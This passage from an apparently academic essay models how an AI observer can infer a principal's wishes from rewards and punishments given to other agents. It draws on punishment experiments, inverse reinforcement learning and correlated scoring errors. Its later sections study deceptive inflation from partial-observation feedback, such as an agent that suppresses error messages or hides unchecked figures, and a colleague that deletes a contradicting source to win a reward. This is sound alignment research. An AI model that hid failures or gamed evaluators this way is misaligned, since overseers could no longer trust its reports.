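The researchers tested the model in three studies with 1,254 adults in the United States, and registered their predictions before collecting data. Participants read about imaginary societies in which, for example, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants had no prior opinions about daxing, so the researchers could control what they believed about it. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how biased it was for or against the target, and how selfish it was. They answered once before learning what the authority had done, then again for each of its three possible responses.

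In study 1, each of 358 people read six such stories. In one, the authority cared about justice, and in another it didn't particularly care. Three others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong and harmless, respectively, and the last gave no information about the authority's concern for justice or the act's wrongness. When participants knew nothing about the act but believed that the authority cared about justice, they judged the act 1.28 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. Harsh punishment added 0.61 points compared with mild punishment. When the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference between punishing and doing nothing was 0.59 points smaller. About half of the effect therefore remained, although the paper describes this as a failure to communicate wrongness.

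A 2023 forerunner with 100 participants, also called *What people learn from punishment*, found a similar reduction. Its participants were also much more likely to answer "I don't know" about the act's wrongness if the authority didn't care about justice.

Punishment also changed what people thought of the authority. When participants already believed that an act was wrong, they rated an authority that punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one that did nothing. When they believed that the act was harmless, the punishing authority scored about 1.5 points lower than the inactive one and also seemed biased against the target. An authority that did nothing about an act they believed was wrong seemed biased in the target's favour. In five experiments reported in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025), observers who agreed with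 a punished act likewise thought less of the punisher.

The researchers checked the model's fit by setting its constants on five of the six stories and predicting the judgements in the sixth. For studies 2 and 3 they kept the constants from study 1, so they were predicting new people's judgements in new circumstances. They compared the model with two simpler approaches that predicted each judgement separately, one from the harm to the target alone and the other from that harm and the authority's own gain or loss. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief.

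| Judgement | Model, study 1 | Model, studies 2 and 3 | Better of the two simpler approaches, studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The low figure for selfishness in study 1 is unsurprising, because the authority had nothing to gain or lose there. The correlations use averages over many participants, so individuals' reasoning may fit the model less neatly.

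All the participants were English-speaking adults in one country, and they only had to report beliefs, not act on them. The authorities were fictional, so they had no real motives to discover. The studies therefore show how people interpret punishment, but not how often they are right or how an AI system would interpret the same stories. A machine observer could use the model as its observation model, but someone would still have to check it against real principals.

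### Friends, rivals and self-interest

In study 2, with 535 people, the authority was the target's ally, its competitor or neither. Participants learned more about the act's wrongness from unexpected responses, such as when an ally punished it or a competitor didn't punish it. The effect was clear when participants had no other information about the authority or the act, but borderline when they had read that the authority cared about justice (p = 0.057).

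The Boltzmann rule explains why an unexpected response reveals more. In the earlier example of the agreeable, false report, suppose that β = 1 and that fondness for the second assistant subtracts 1.5 from the value of correcting it, while dislike adds 1.5. This dislike is milder than the hostility above, because the director still takes the report into account.

| Director's attitude to the second assistant | Chance of correction under T | Chance of correction under P | Belief in T after a correction | Belief in T after silence |
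|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fond | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Dislikes it | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

An observer that knows the director's favourites should therefore pay particular attention when she corrects one of them.

Study 3, with 361 people, varied whether punishing cost the authority something, benefited it or did neither. Participants judged an authority more just and less selfish the more its choice went against its own interest. The model predicted only part of this pattern. Participants also judged unjust authorities to be more selfish in general, which the model doesn't predict, and they didn't always accept what the stories said about the authority's costs and benefits. The study couldn't show much about how self-interest affects judgements of the act, because participants had already read that the act was wrong or harmless.

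*Norm-signalling punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) does address that, in an experiment with real money. In the United Kingdom, 883 people took part in groups of three, as players A, B and C. B chose between a communal project, which paid everyone £8, and an exclusive one, which paid B and one other player £12 each and the third £6. Before B chose, A could impose a £2 fee on each of the two players who would gain from the exclusive project. In one version, A was the player left out, so the fee served A's own interest. In the other, C was left out, and the fee could only cost A money. B's payoffs were the same in both versions, and the exclusive project paid B more even with the fee.

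Before learning that they would play as C, participants rated how appropriate each of B's choices was, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the fee served A's interest, it narrowed the gap between the ratings of the communal and the exclusive project from 1.75 points to 0.73, so the selfish choice looked less bad. When A had nothing to gain, the gap hardly changed (1.44 and 1.38), although participants expected other people to disapprove of the selfish choice more. The players in B's position behaved accordingly. The self-serving fee left the share who chose the communal project at about 48%, while the other fee raised it from 38.5% to 55.4%. The share who chose the communal project only if there was no fee was 13.4% when the fee was self-serving and 4.1% when it wasn't.

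This is stronger evidence than a story about daxing, because B's choices had consequences for real people. But the raters may have been judging a different act, retaliation against a self-serving fee, and thought B was entitled to it, without changing their minds about selfishness in general. The published version, *The motive matters* (2024), adds that punishment sends a somewhat weaker message about what is right when it costs the punisher less. In an earlier experiment, Xiao's *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (2013) found that people no longer took punishment as a sign of wrongdoing if they knew that the punisher could profit from it.

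The observer can't ignore all self-interested treatment, though. People in these experiments judged whether an act was wrong, while the observer has to work out what the director wants. If she strikes out a paragraph because it makes her department look bad, her self-interest is part of what she wants from a report. It is a distraction only when it has nothing to do with the report, for example if she cuts the second assistant's budget to spend the money on her own travel.

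*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes the opposing view that people who watch a sanction learn the same thing about what the sanctioner discourages, whatever the sanctioner's motive. This is plausible for an observer that only wants to predict what the director will punish the second assistant for. But an observer deciding whether to change its own reports needs to know the motive, because if the director punished the second assistant out of dislike, the observer has no reason to write differently.

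### Why shared evidence may not produce agreement

If what observers learn from a punishment depends on what they already believe, two observers can learn different things from the same punishments. The researchers tested this in a fourth study, which they registered separately. Participants read that on each of four days an authority had harshly punished someone for daxing. One group of 57 had first read that daxing was wrong. Another group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but had read that the authority cared about justice. By the fourth day, both groups thought that daxing was wrong and that the authority was just.

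A third group, of 56, had read that daxing was harmless. After four punishments, they still rated it, on average, 2 points less wrong than the group that had read it was wrong. The two groups had started out equally unsure about the authority's motives, but their disagreement about the act led them to differ by about 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice. The model predicted both results, so people can end up divided in this way even if everybody updates rationally.

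Observers who disagree about a principal's motives can also come to disagree about its preferences, even if they agreed about those preferences at first. Suppose two observers both give T a probability of 0.5, but one thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the director is hostile to the second assistant, and the other thinks there is a 0.9 chance. After watching her correct many agreeable, false reports, the trusting observer gives T a probability of 0.95 and the suspicious one only 0.53.

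Other evidence could bring the observers back into agreement. If the director then lets four accurate and agreeable reports stand, the suspicious observer's belief in T rises from 0.53 to 0.98, because a hostile director would probably have sent most of them back. The participants in the fourth study never got such evidence, since every story they read was about the same act and harsh punishment. An observer that suspects its principal of bias should therefore look for different kinds of cases before looking for more of the same kind.

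People also bring general attitudes to what they see. *Learning from punishment* (2025), MIT's account of this research, reports that participants with more authoritarian attitudes tended to judge punished acts as more wrong and authorities as more just. In the researchers' simulations of further punishments, these differences either persisted or grew.

### Punishing for an audience

So far, the director has treated the second assistant as though nobody else were watching. If she knows that others will judge her by what she does, she may correct a report partly to seem fair or careful. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, add this motive to the authority's choice:

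value with an audience = value without one + α_reputation × Pr(desired impression | action).

To work out the last term, the punisher imagines what an audience would infer from each action. The imagined audience infers motive from action, as above, but assumes that the punisher isn't acting for show.

A cost can make punishing more attractive to people who want to look unselfish, and a small reward can make it less attractive. Radkani and colleagues compared these predictions with earlier experiments. In one, people could spend up to 45 of their 50 cents on punishing a stranger who had divided money unfairly. They punished more often and more harshly when the person watching would later decide whether to trust them with money. In another, people who were being watched punished less if they had first had a chance to help someone, which gave them a different way to look unselfish. In a third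 set of experiments, people were less willing to punish for a small reward than for none, but a very large reward restored their willingness. The researchers chose the model's numerical settings by hand to reproduce these patterns, so the comparison shows that the model can explain the results but doesn't test its predictions.

An audience can make the director's corrections less or more informative, depending on what she wants it to believe. An unsuspecting audience will believe T with probability 0.89 if she corrects the agreeable, false report and 0.18 if she lets it stand. Suppose it is worth 3 to her for the audience to be certain of what she wants it to believe. If she wants to seem to value accuracy, whether or not she does, correcting the report gains her an extra 3 × (0.89 − 0.18), or about 2.1. If she wants the audience to learn her real preference, correcting the report gains her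 2.1 under T but loses her 2.1 under P.

| What the director wants her audience to believe | Chance of correction under T | Chance of correction under P | Belief in T after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no audience in mind | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| That she values accuracy | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| The truth about her preference | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that the observer knows the director's motive. If the observer doesn't notice that she is performing for an audience in the middle row, it will believe T with probability 0.89 when the evidence supports only 0.67. Silence is also stronger evidence in that row. If a director who wants to seem to value accuracy lets a false report stand in front of everybody, belief in T should fall to 0.05, compared with 0.18 if she had no audience in mind.

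*A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* also distinguishes an authority that wants to shape its audience's moral beliefs from one that wants the audience to think well of it. These aims can conflict when the audience is divided, although this work so far consists of simulations. For example, a director might have one assistant that trusts her and another that suspects her of bias. She might correct a false report to teach the trusting assistant, or let it stand to reassure the suspicious one.

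People who punish for show may still care whether the punishment is deserved. Jordan and Kteily (2024), in *Punitive but Discerning*, ran eight studies with 15,472 Americans on political offences. Having an audience that shared their politics made people punish more, even in doubtful cases and when they personally questioned whether punishing was right. But it increased punishment in clear cases at least as much as in doubtful ones. The observer can therefore still learn from public punishment, though usually less than from private punishment. If an audience raises the chance of a correction from 0.8 to 0.9 under T and from 0.1 to 0.2 under P, the difference between the two chances stays at 0.7, but a correction multiplies the odds in favour of T by 4.5 instead of 8.

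A display is more convincing when it is expensive. Suppose correcting the false report means refunding a client, which costs the director 3 on the same scale, and everybody knows this. A director who only wants to seem to value accuracy will now seldom make the correction. Repeating the calculation for the middle row with this cost gives a belief in T of 0.95 after a correction. The cost has to be large compared with what the impression is worth to her, since a small cost may just make the pretence more convincing.

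Good manners are easier to imitate. In MIT's account, Saxe advises authorities to make a punishment look proportionate and motivated by care for the person's long-term good, so that people will learn from it instead of seeing the authority as a bully. A bully can follow this advice too, so a kind note on the second assistant's report is weak evidence that the director wishes that assistant well, especially if she copied the note to the whole office.

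The observer can learn more by finding out which treatments the director expected others to see. If she corrects nearly every false report at the weekly meeting, she could easily hold either preference. The marked-up drafts that only she and the second assistant were meant to read are better evidence. If she corrected most of the agreeable errors there too, she probably wants accuracy. If she let most of them through, the corrections at the meeting were probably for show.

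## Whether the principal wants the same from every agent

Even if the director's corrections to the second assistant are sincere and fair, she may want the observer to do something different. The argument for watching others depends on the assumption that the same preferences govern how she treats every agent. Differences in treatment don't always mean that her preferences differ.

A hospital wants its surgeons to operate on patients and its porters not to. Both wants come from a single preference for patients to recover, since an operation helps only if a surgeon does it. A porter who sees the hospital reward a surgeon for operating shouldn't try to operate himself, but he can still learn how much the hospital values recovery.

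A principal may also actually want different things from different agents. The director may let a favourite hand in work late and reprimand everyone else for it. She may allow the second assistant to quote from the payroll files and forbid the observer to do so. If the observer sees the second assistant quote a salary without a reprimand and then quotes one itself, it breaks a rule that never applied to the second assistant.

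There is no sharp line between the two kinds of case. The payroll rule may come from a single wish that as few agents as possible see the files, and a preference with enough exceptions can describe any pattern of treatment, even favouritism. The observer needs to judge how much of what it sees applies to its own work, and that depends on what it knows about the two roles.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives roles even more weight. It argues that an AI system serving someone only in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role, and that preferences are only data for learning those standards. On this view, the director's treatment of a speechwriter matters to the observer only where the same standards apply to speeches and reports. The observer would still have to work out which standards those are.

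### A shared part and a part for the role

We can write what the principal wants from agent i as a sum:

Rᵢ(x) = S(x) + Dᵢ(x),

where Rᵢ(x) is how much she values x when agent i does it, S is the same for every agent, and Dᵢ depends on agent i's role. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for a person who faces a series of tasks, with S unknown and the task's own part known. One of their examples is a self-driving car. It's easy to write a reward for parallel parking, but a car can park successfully and still box in its neighbours. Courtesy to other drivers belongs to S, because it applies on every trip.

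Suppose the director's marks show that adding a table of figures to the second assistant's reports is worth 7 to her. The observer knows that the accounts department uses these tables, and that this use makes up 4 of the 7. The shared part is therefore 3, and the observer, whose own readers have no special use for tables, should expect 3 for its own reports. If it had estimated the accounts department's use at only 1, it would have expected 6. Any error about the other agent's role or its own changes what the observer expects for itself by the same amount.

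Known differences between roles can even help identify S. Watching a single task isn't enough, but Amin and colleagues show that a learner that can choose the tasks can find S by binary search. Let c be how much the director minds disclosing a private detail in anyone's report, and suppose the observer knows only that c is between 0 and 8. If she leaves in a detail that adds 4 to a report's value, c is below 4. If she then removes one that adds 2, c is above 2. Each well-chosen case halves the range, so ten cases narrow it to less than 0.01. The observer could then decide whether to give the reason for the colleague's medical leave by comparing c with what that reason would add to its own report.

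An observer usually can't choose its colleagues' tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues count the learner's mistakes, which are tasks where its plan falls short by more than ε and the person has to demonstrate a better one. Their algorithm keeps a region of possible values for S and acts on the value at its centre. After each mistake, it discards the half of the region that the demonstration rules out. If S consists of d unknown numbers, the algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, whatever tasks it is given. Similar tasks teach it little about S, but it makes few mistakes on them.

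### How varied the roles have to be

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) used a simulated robot arm to test rewards that were partly shared across tasks. Each task, such as closing a drawer, had its own known reward, plus an unknown part common to all tasks. In one set of experiments, the shared part was a preference for moving the end of the arm at a certain speed. The researchers inferred this part from experts' behaviour, then used it to train new agents from scratch.

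When all the experts did one task with one target, the correlation between the inferred reward and the true one was only 0.18, and new agents didn't move at the right speed even on that same task. With five targets for one task, such as drawers in different places, new agents reached 82 to 93% of the intended speed on new targets, but only 20 to 50% on other tasks. With six different tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on a task that none of these experts had done. On that task, the new agent's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert and 0.32 for an agent trained without the shared part.

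Learning the two parts of the reward separately also mattered. A method that learned each task's whole reward at once completed the unseen task only about two thirds of the time, even though it had demonstrations of that task.

An observer that follows one colleague through many similar reports is like the learner with five targets. It may learn what the director wants from that job without learning what she wants from everyone. Watching a colleague with a quite different job would help it more. Glazer and colleagues built a shared preference into every expert, so their results show how to find such a preference where one exists, but not how often real principals have one.

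An agent can learn a shared rule from what its colleagues don't do. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer constraints such as that a kitchen robot must not break plates, whatever its task. If an expert passes up an action that would have earned it more reward, the action is probably forbidden. So if the second assistant could improve its forecasts by questioning a rival's employees but never does, the observer may infer that the director forbids it.

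When applied to only one task, this reasoning tends to rule out everything the expert didn't do. Similarly, the observer might conclude that it mustn't phone clients just because the second assistant has no need to. Seeing a third assistant phone clients would correct this mistake if the same rules apply to everyone, as Kim and colleagues assume. But if the third assistant had special permission, the observer would wrongly conclude that it may phone clients too.

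Their condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must give up some reward to obey the constraint. With 18 states and five actions, that means 90 policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic and aim instead for an agent that is about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward.

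### The limit on borrowed evidence

If the observer doesn't know how its role changes what the director wants, there is a limit to what it can learn from other agents. Suppose she wants reports of different lengths from different assistants. Let θᵢ be the number of pages she wants from agent i, with

θᵢ = μ + dᵢ,

where μ is a common mean and the departures dᵢ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The observer is agent 0 and starts with no idea of μ. It can also get evidence about its own case, such as a remark by the director about how long its reports should be. Each such observation has an error variance of 1.

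One own observation therefore leaves the observer's estimate of θ₀ with a variance of 1, and so a precision of 1. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is the usual measure of evidence here because the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up.

Now suppose the observer has no observation of its own target but knows exactly what the director wants from the second assistant. The two targets differ by θ₀ − θ₁ = d₀ − d₁, which has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and therefore precision 1/2. Perfect knowledge of one other agent's target is thus worth half as much as one observation of the observer's own target.

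If the observer knows the targets of n other agents, its best guess of its own target θ₀ is their average. The error in this guess is d₀ minus the average of the other agents' departures. This error has variance 1 + 1/n, so the guess has precision n/(n + 1). The precision approaches 1 as n grows, so perfect knowledge about very many agents is about as informative as one observation of the observer's own target. By then the observer knows μ almost exactly, but it can't learn its own departure d₀ from the other agents.

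Suppose the director wants exactly five pages from the second assistant, and one of her remarks suggests she wants eight from the observer. The observer should aim for (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 8)/1.5 = 7 pages. If five were instead the average for very many assistants, the observer should aim for 6.5.

Let τ² be the variance between roles in what the principal wants, and σ² the error variance of one of the agent's own observations. Watching one other agent is then worth at most σ²/(2τ²) own observations, and watching very many is worth at most σ²/τ². With σ² = 1, these limits change with τ² as follows.

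| Variance between roles (τ²) | Value of one other agent | Value of ten others | Value of very many others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 25 |

The first agent always supplies half the information that all the others together could. There is no limit to that total if τ², the variance in what the director wants from different agents, is 0. This would be the case for accuracy if the director wanted it equally from everyone.

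How similar colleagues' roles are can matter more than how many colleagues there are. One colleague from a group of similar roles (τ² = 0.25) is worth two of the agent's own observations, at least twice as much as any number of colleagues with τ² = 1. In evolutionary simulations, Smaldino and Pérez Velilla likewise found conditions in which learning mainly from one's own group is advantageous.

In practice, the observer's knowledge of other agents is noisy. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, which discusses using an earlier clinical trial to interpret a new one, gives the variance for this case as 2τ² + σ². If both variances are 1, a remark about the second assistant's reports should count a third as much as a remark about the observer's own. The paper also notes that τ² is usually unknown. The observer can estimate it from how much the other agents' targets differ,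 but only if there are at least two of them.

The calculation also assumes that the observer's departure comes from the same distribution as everyone else's. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* contrasts this assumption, called exchangeability, with a systematic bias between old and new cases. If the observer is the only assistant that writes for outside clients, who want long reports, the average of its colleagues' targets will underestimate its own, no matter how many colleagues it has.

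People discount evidence from others in a similar way, though more than they should. In Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues' *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (2024), groups of four played a game in which each person searched an alien ocean for a different salt. Participants could see one another's choices and results, and their payoffs had a correlation of about 0.6. In simulated evolution, a strategy that treated other people's results as noisier versions of one's own took over every starting population. The same strategy best described the participants, but the noise setting that fitted them was nearly four times the best value in the simulations. Participants who relied more on others tended to earn more.

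When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.1, a model that ignored other people fitted best. Ignoring them was sensible because knowing a correlated payoff exactly removes a share of the uncertainty equal to the correlation squared, which is 36% at a correlation of 0.6 but only 1% at 0.1.

### Learning several agents' rewards at once

Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea of a common mean to whole reward functions. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each demonstrator's reward comes from the same unknown distribution, and infers the distribution and the individual rewards together. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) instead estimates a baseline reward and penalises each task's reward for departing from it.

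A common mean can mislead if agents fall into distinct groups. If the director wants ten pages from forecasters and two from speechwriters, an average of six pages suits neither group. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method by Choi and Kim that allows for several reward functions and can use what it has learned about earlier agents to estimate the reward behind a new agent's behaviour.

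An observer can learn something from agents even when they want quite different things. *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) represents each agent's reward as a set of shared features multiplied by that agent's own weights. An observer could learn from a speechwriter how to get a quick answer from the accounts department, even if speed matters much less in the observer's own job.

### Matching another agent's actions

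Even if the director wants the same thing from two agents, the observer has to work out which of its own actions would match the other agent's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) describes it as establishing which states and actions of a learner correspond to those of an expert with a different body. *Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer* (2019) requires the robot to start in a posture that corresponds to the person's and pass through corresponding subgoals to reach corresponding poses.

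Imitation requires a decision about what should match between the learner and the demonstrator. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) raises this issue about Chrystopher Nehaniv's definition of imitation, which requires only that their behaviour be similar. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes matching the meaning of a task from matching how an object should change. Matching the meaning lets agents with very different bodies learn from each other, but a robot still has to work out how to move safely and recover from failures.

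Suppose the director reprimands the assistant that keeps her diary for moving a meeting without telling her. The more useful lesson for the observer is "don't change something she relies on without telling her", which implies that it shouldn't quietly revise a forecast she has already used. "Don't move meetings" is too narrow to help, because the observer doesn't keep her diary, and "keep the director informed" is so general that it might lead the observer to interrupt her every hour.

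Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues solve their version of the problem by defining a distance between the poses of two different arms and training one arm to reduce it. The observer can't simply pick such a measure, because which similarities matter depends on what the director wants. It has to consider possible matches and possible preferences together.

In third-person imitation, the learner sees the demonstrator from outside. *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes two approaches. One translates the demonstration into the learner's point of view, and the other looks for features that stay the same in both views. In the simple simulated tasks of *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017), a learner that allowed for the change of viewpoint did nearly as well as one with first-person demonstrations. A policy trained on first-person data failed badly when applied directly to the third-person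 setting.

These methods assume that the learner should do what the demonstrator did. A robot porter could use them to reproduce a surgeon's incision perfectly, even though a porter's role is not to operate. Because of this assumption, these methods solve a different problem from those that separate shared preferences from roles.

| Work | What it takes to be common | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
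| Amin and colleagues | Part of the reward, and the available states and actions | The known task reward and the effects of actions |
| Glazer and colleagues | Part of the reward, and the robot's body | The known task reward |
| Kim and colleagues | The constraint and the effects of actions | The known task reward |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | The distribution that rewards come from | Each demonstrator's reward |
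| *PsiPhi-Learning* | The environment and the features that matter | The weight each agent gives to them |
| Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues | The movement to reproduce | The body |
| *Third-Person Imitation Learning* | The task | The viewpoint |

### Signs that a treatment is meant for one agent

The director may give a reason. "We never print salaries" applies to the observer too, while "you aren't cleared for payroll" may apply only to the agent being addressed. But people seldom state exactly whom a rule covers, as Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms*. People learn that only cashiers may take money from the register, usually without hearing a list of everyone who is forbidden to.

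In a study by Partington and colleagues, 480 adults and 120 children saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups break a new rule. Adults and seven- to eight-year-olds used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule also applied to the other group, while younger children tended to assume that it did. Both adults and children inferred general rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicted. An observer with the same bias would follow some rules that were not meant for it.

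Consistency across recipients is also evidence of how widely a rule applies. Suppose half the assistants are forecasters, and the observer sees the director reprimand four assistants for late work, all of them forecasters. If the rule applies to everyone and all are equally likely to be late, the chance that all four would be forecasters is 1/16. If it applies only to forecasters, the chance is 1, so the odds in favour of the narrower rule rise 16-fold. But if the observer can see only the forecasters' reprimands, all four would be forecasters under either rule, and the odds don't change.

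The observer may not be able to tell from its own record whether the director wants the same thing from it as from the second assistant. A director who wants accuracy from the second assistant and agreement from the observer would have given the observer the same 200 rewards as one who wants accuracy from both. Even if she treats the two alike on questions where she is right, she might treat them differently on questions where she is wrong.

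When an agent changes roles, an observer can learn whether the principal was responding to the agent or to its role. Suppose the director always strikes optimistic guesses out of the second assistant's forecasts. Then that assistant moves to speechwriting, and a new assistant takes over the forecasts.

| Whose optimistic guesses she objects to | Second assistant's speeches | New assistant's forecasts |
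|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | She strikes them out | She strikes them out |
| Forecasters' | She lets them stand | She strikes them out |
| The second assistant's | She strikes them out | She lets them stand |

The observer needs to see both outcomes. If it sees only that the principal still corrects the second assistant, it can't tell whether she objects to such guesses from everyone or is hostile to that assistant. It also has to allow for the possibility that she is more lenient with a beginner.

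## Errors that the observer and the observed share

A shared error is a mistake in judging conduct that affects both the observer's rewards and the observed agents' rewards. For example, a fair director who wants the same from every assistant can still misjudge them all in the same way, because all their marks come from the same skim and the same source-checking program. The argument for watching others assumes that there are no shared errors (premise 4). If there are, even a long record may contain very little evidence of what the principal wants.

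### Ten corrections that count for less than one

Suppose the scoring process now corrects reports on the director's behalf. The process has a 0.2 chance of being faulty, in which case it corrects every agreeable, false report, whatever she wants. If it works properly, it corrects such a report with probability 0.8 under T and 0.1 under P, just as she did. A correction therefore has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 under T and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 under P, so seeing one multiplies the odds in favour of T by 3.

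Now the observer sees ten agreeable, false reports by its colleagues come back corrected. If each report had its own independent chance of meeting a fault, the ten corrections would favour T by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But if they all went through one process, it was faulty for all of them or for none:

Pr(ten corrections | T) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.286

Pr(ten corrections | P) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.200

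The ten corrections then favour T by only 1.4 to 1, less than a single correction does. A faulty process always corrects all ten reports, whereas a working one does so only 11% of the time even if T is true. The unbroken run is therefore mainly evidence of a fault, and corrections from a faulty process give no information about the director. An observer that started with even odds between T and P should raise its belief in a fault from 0.2 to 0.82.

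| Corrections in a row | Odds for T, independent faults | Odds for T, one common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.05 |

The observer would learn far more if the process had let two of the ten reports stand. A faulty process would have corrected them all, so even one uncorrected report proves that this process works. Each of the eight corrections then multiplies the odds by 8, and each uncorrected report multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, which favours T by about 830,000 to 1. With independent faults, the same two uncorrected reports would have counted against T and left the odds at 324 to 1. In practice, a faulty process seldom corrects every report, so an uncorrected report will usually weaken the suspicion of a fault without removing it. An observer should still be wary of a record with no exceptions.

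The observer should also look for treatment of its colleagues that didn't come through the same process. One correction in the director's own handwriting multiplies the odds by 8, more than all ten corrections from the process combined. The observer's own marks can't replace this evidence, because they come from that process too.

### What the process marks and what the principal wants

Under hypothesis G, the assistant should simply produce whatever the scoring process marks highly. If the same process scores everyone, no amount of watching can rule this hypothesis out. An observer with a thousand colleagues to watch would learn in great detail which reports earn high marks, but not whether the director wants those reports.

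Some treatment depends on the process even though it can look independent. If the payroll office calculates each assistant's yearly bonus from its average mark, the bonus adds no information beyond the marks, even though it comes from different people on a different date.

A reward that the director withdraws is different, because the withdrawal can favor T over G. Suppose the process gives the second assistant's false report a 1 and the assistant gets a bonus. A month later a client finds the error, and the director takes the bonus back. Say she would do this with probability 0.7 under T but only 0.05 under G, since the report did earn its high mark. The withdrawal then multiplies the odds of T against G by 14. It is weaker evidence against P, because a director who likes agreement may still be angry about an error that embarrassed her in front of a client. If she would withdraw the bonus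 with probability 0.35 under P, the odds of T against P only double.

Someone who believes G could reply that withdrawals are also part of the process, and that the director wants reports whose marks last. This broader version of G makes the same predictions as T about every error that somebody discovers. They differ on errors that nobody discovers, but the director can't respond to those. The closest we can get to a test is to have an assistant admit an error that nobody would otherwise have found. If the director thanks it, she probably cares about more than the final mark.

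### Colleagues who fool the principal

The director may also reward a colleague for something it didn't do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI system learns from people's comparisons between examples of its behaviour. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happens. Lang and colleagues assume that people see only part of it, form a belief about the rest, and prefer whichever example seems better on average given that belief.

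In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages during the second installation. If that installation doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent will learn from her comparisons to hide its failures. In another example, a successful installation doesn't appear in the log unless the agent turns on detailed messages, which the evaluator would rather not read. If she suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the work, it will learn from her comparisons to fill the log with messages.

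To define these two faults, Lang and colleagues compare the true value of what an agent does with its apparent value, which is the average value of everything the evaluator thinks may have happened. The difference is her overestimation if the apparent value is higher and her underestimation if it is lower. Relative to some reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises both the average overestimation and the average apparent value, and overjustification if it lowers both the average underestimation and the average true value. Lang and colleagues' example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves her adviser better informed but leaves them no time to discuss what to do next.

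They prove that these are the only ways to go wrong, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

If one policy is best for apparent value but not for true value, and another is best for true value but not for apparent value, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore involve more overestimation or less underestimation than the second. More overestimation together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

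The fault a principal encourages depends on how trusting she is. Suppose the principal is a director, and a report is worth 10 to her if its figures are sound and −5 if it relies on an unchecked figure. When a report comes with neither a warning nor workings, she can't tell which kind it is. A warning that a figure is unchecked raises the report's value from −5 to 3, because she can allow for the problem. Attaching forty pages of workings proves that a report is sound but lowers its value from 10 to 6.

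| Report | True value | Apparent value if she trusts 90% of plain reports | Apparent value if she trusts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked figure, hidden | −5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Unchecked figure, admitted | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound, plain | 10 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Sound, with forty pages of workings | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second assistant learns from the trusting director's rewards to hide unchecked figures, and from the wary director's to attach workings that she doesn't need. With these values, no level of trust avoids both faults. The assistant does better by hiding unchecked figures if the director trusts more than 53% of plain reports, and by attaching unneeded workings if she trusts fewer than 73%, so a director who trusts 60% will get both.

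### Seeing a colleague get away with it

An observer may know more than the director about how a colleague produced a report. Suppose the observer sees the second assistant delete a source that contradicted an agreeable but false report, and the report then receives a 1. As before, the process gives the wrong mark one time in twenty.

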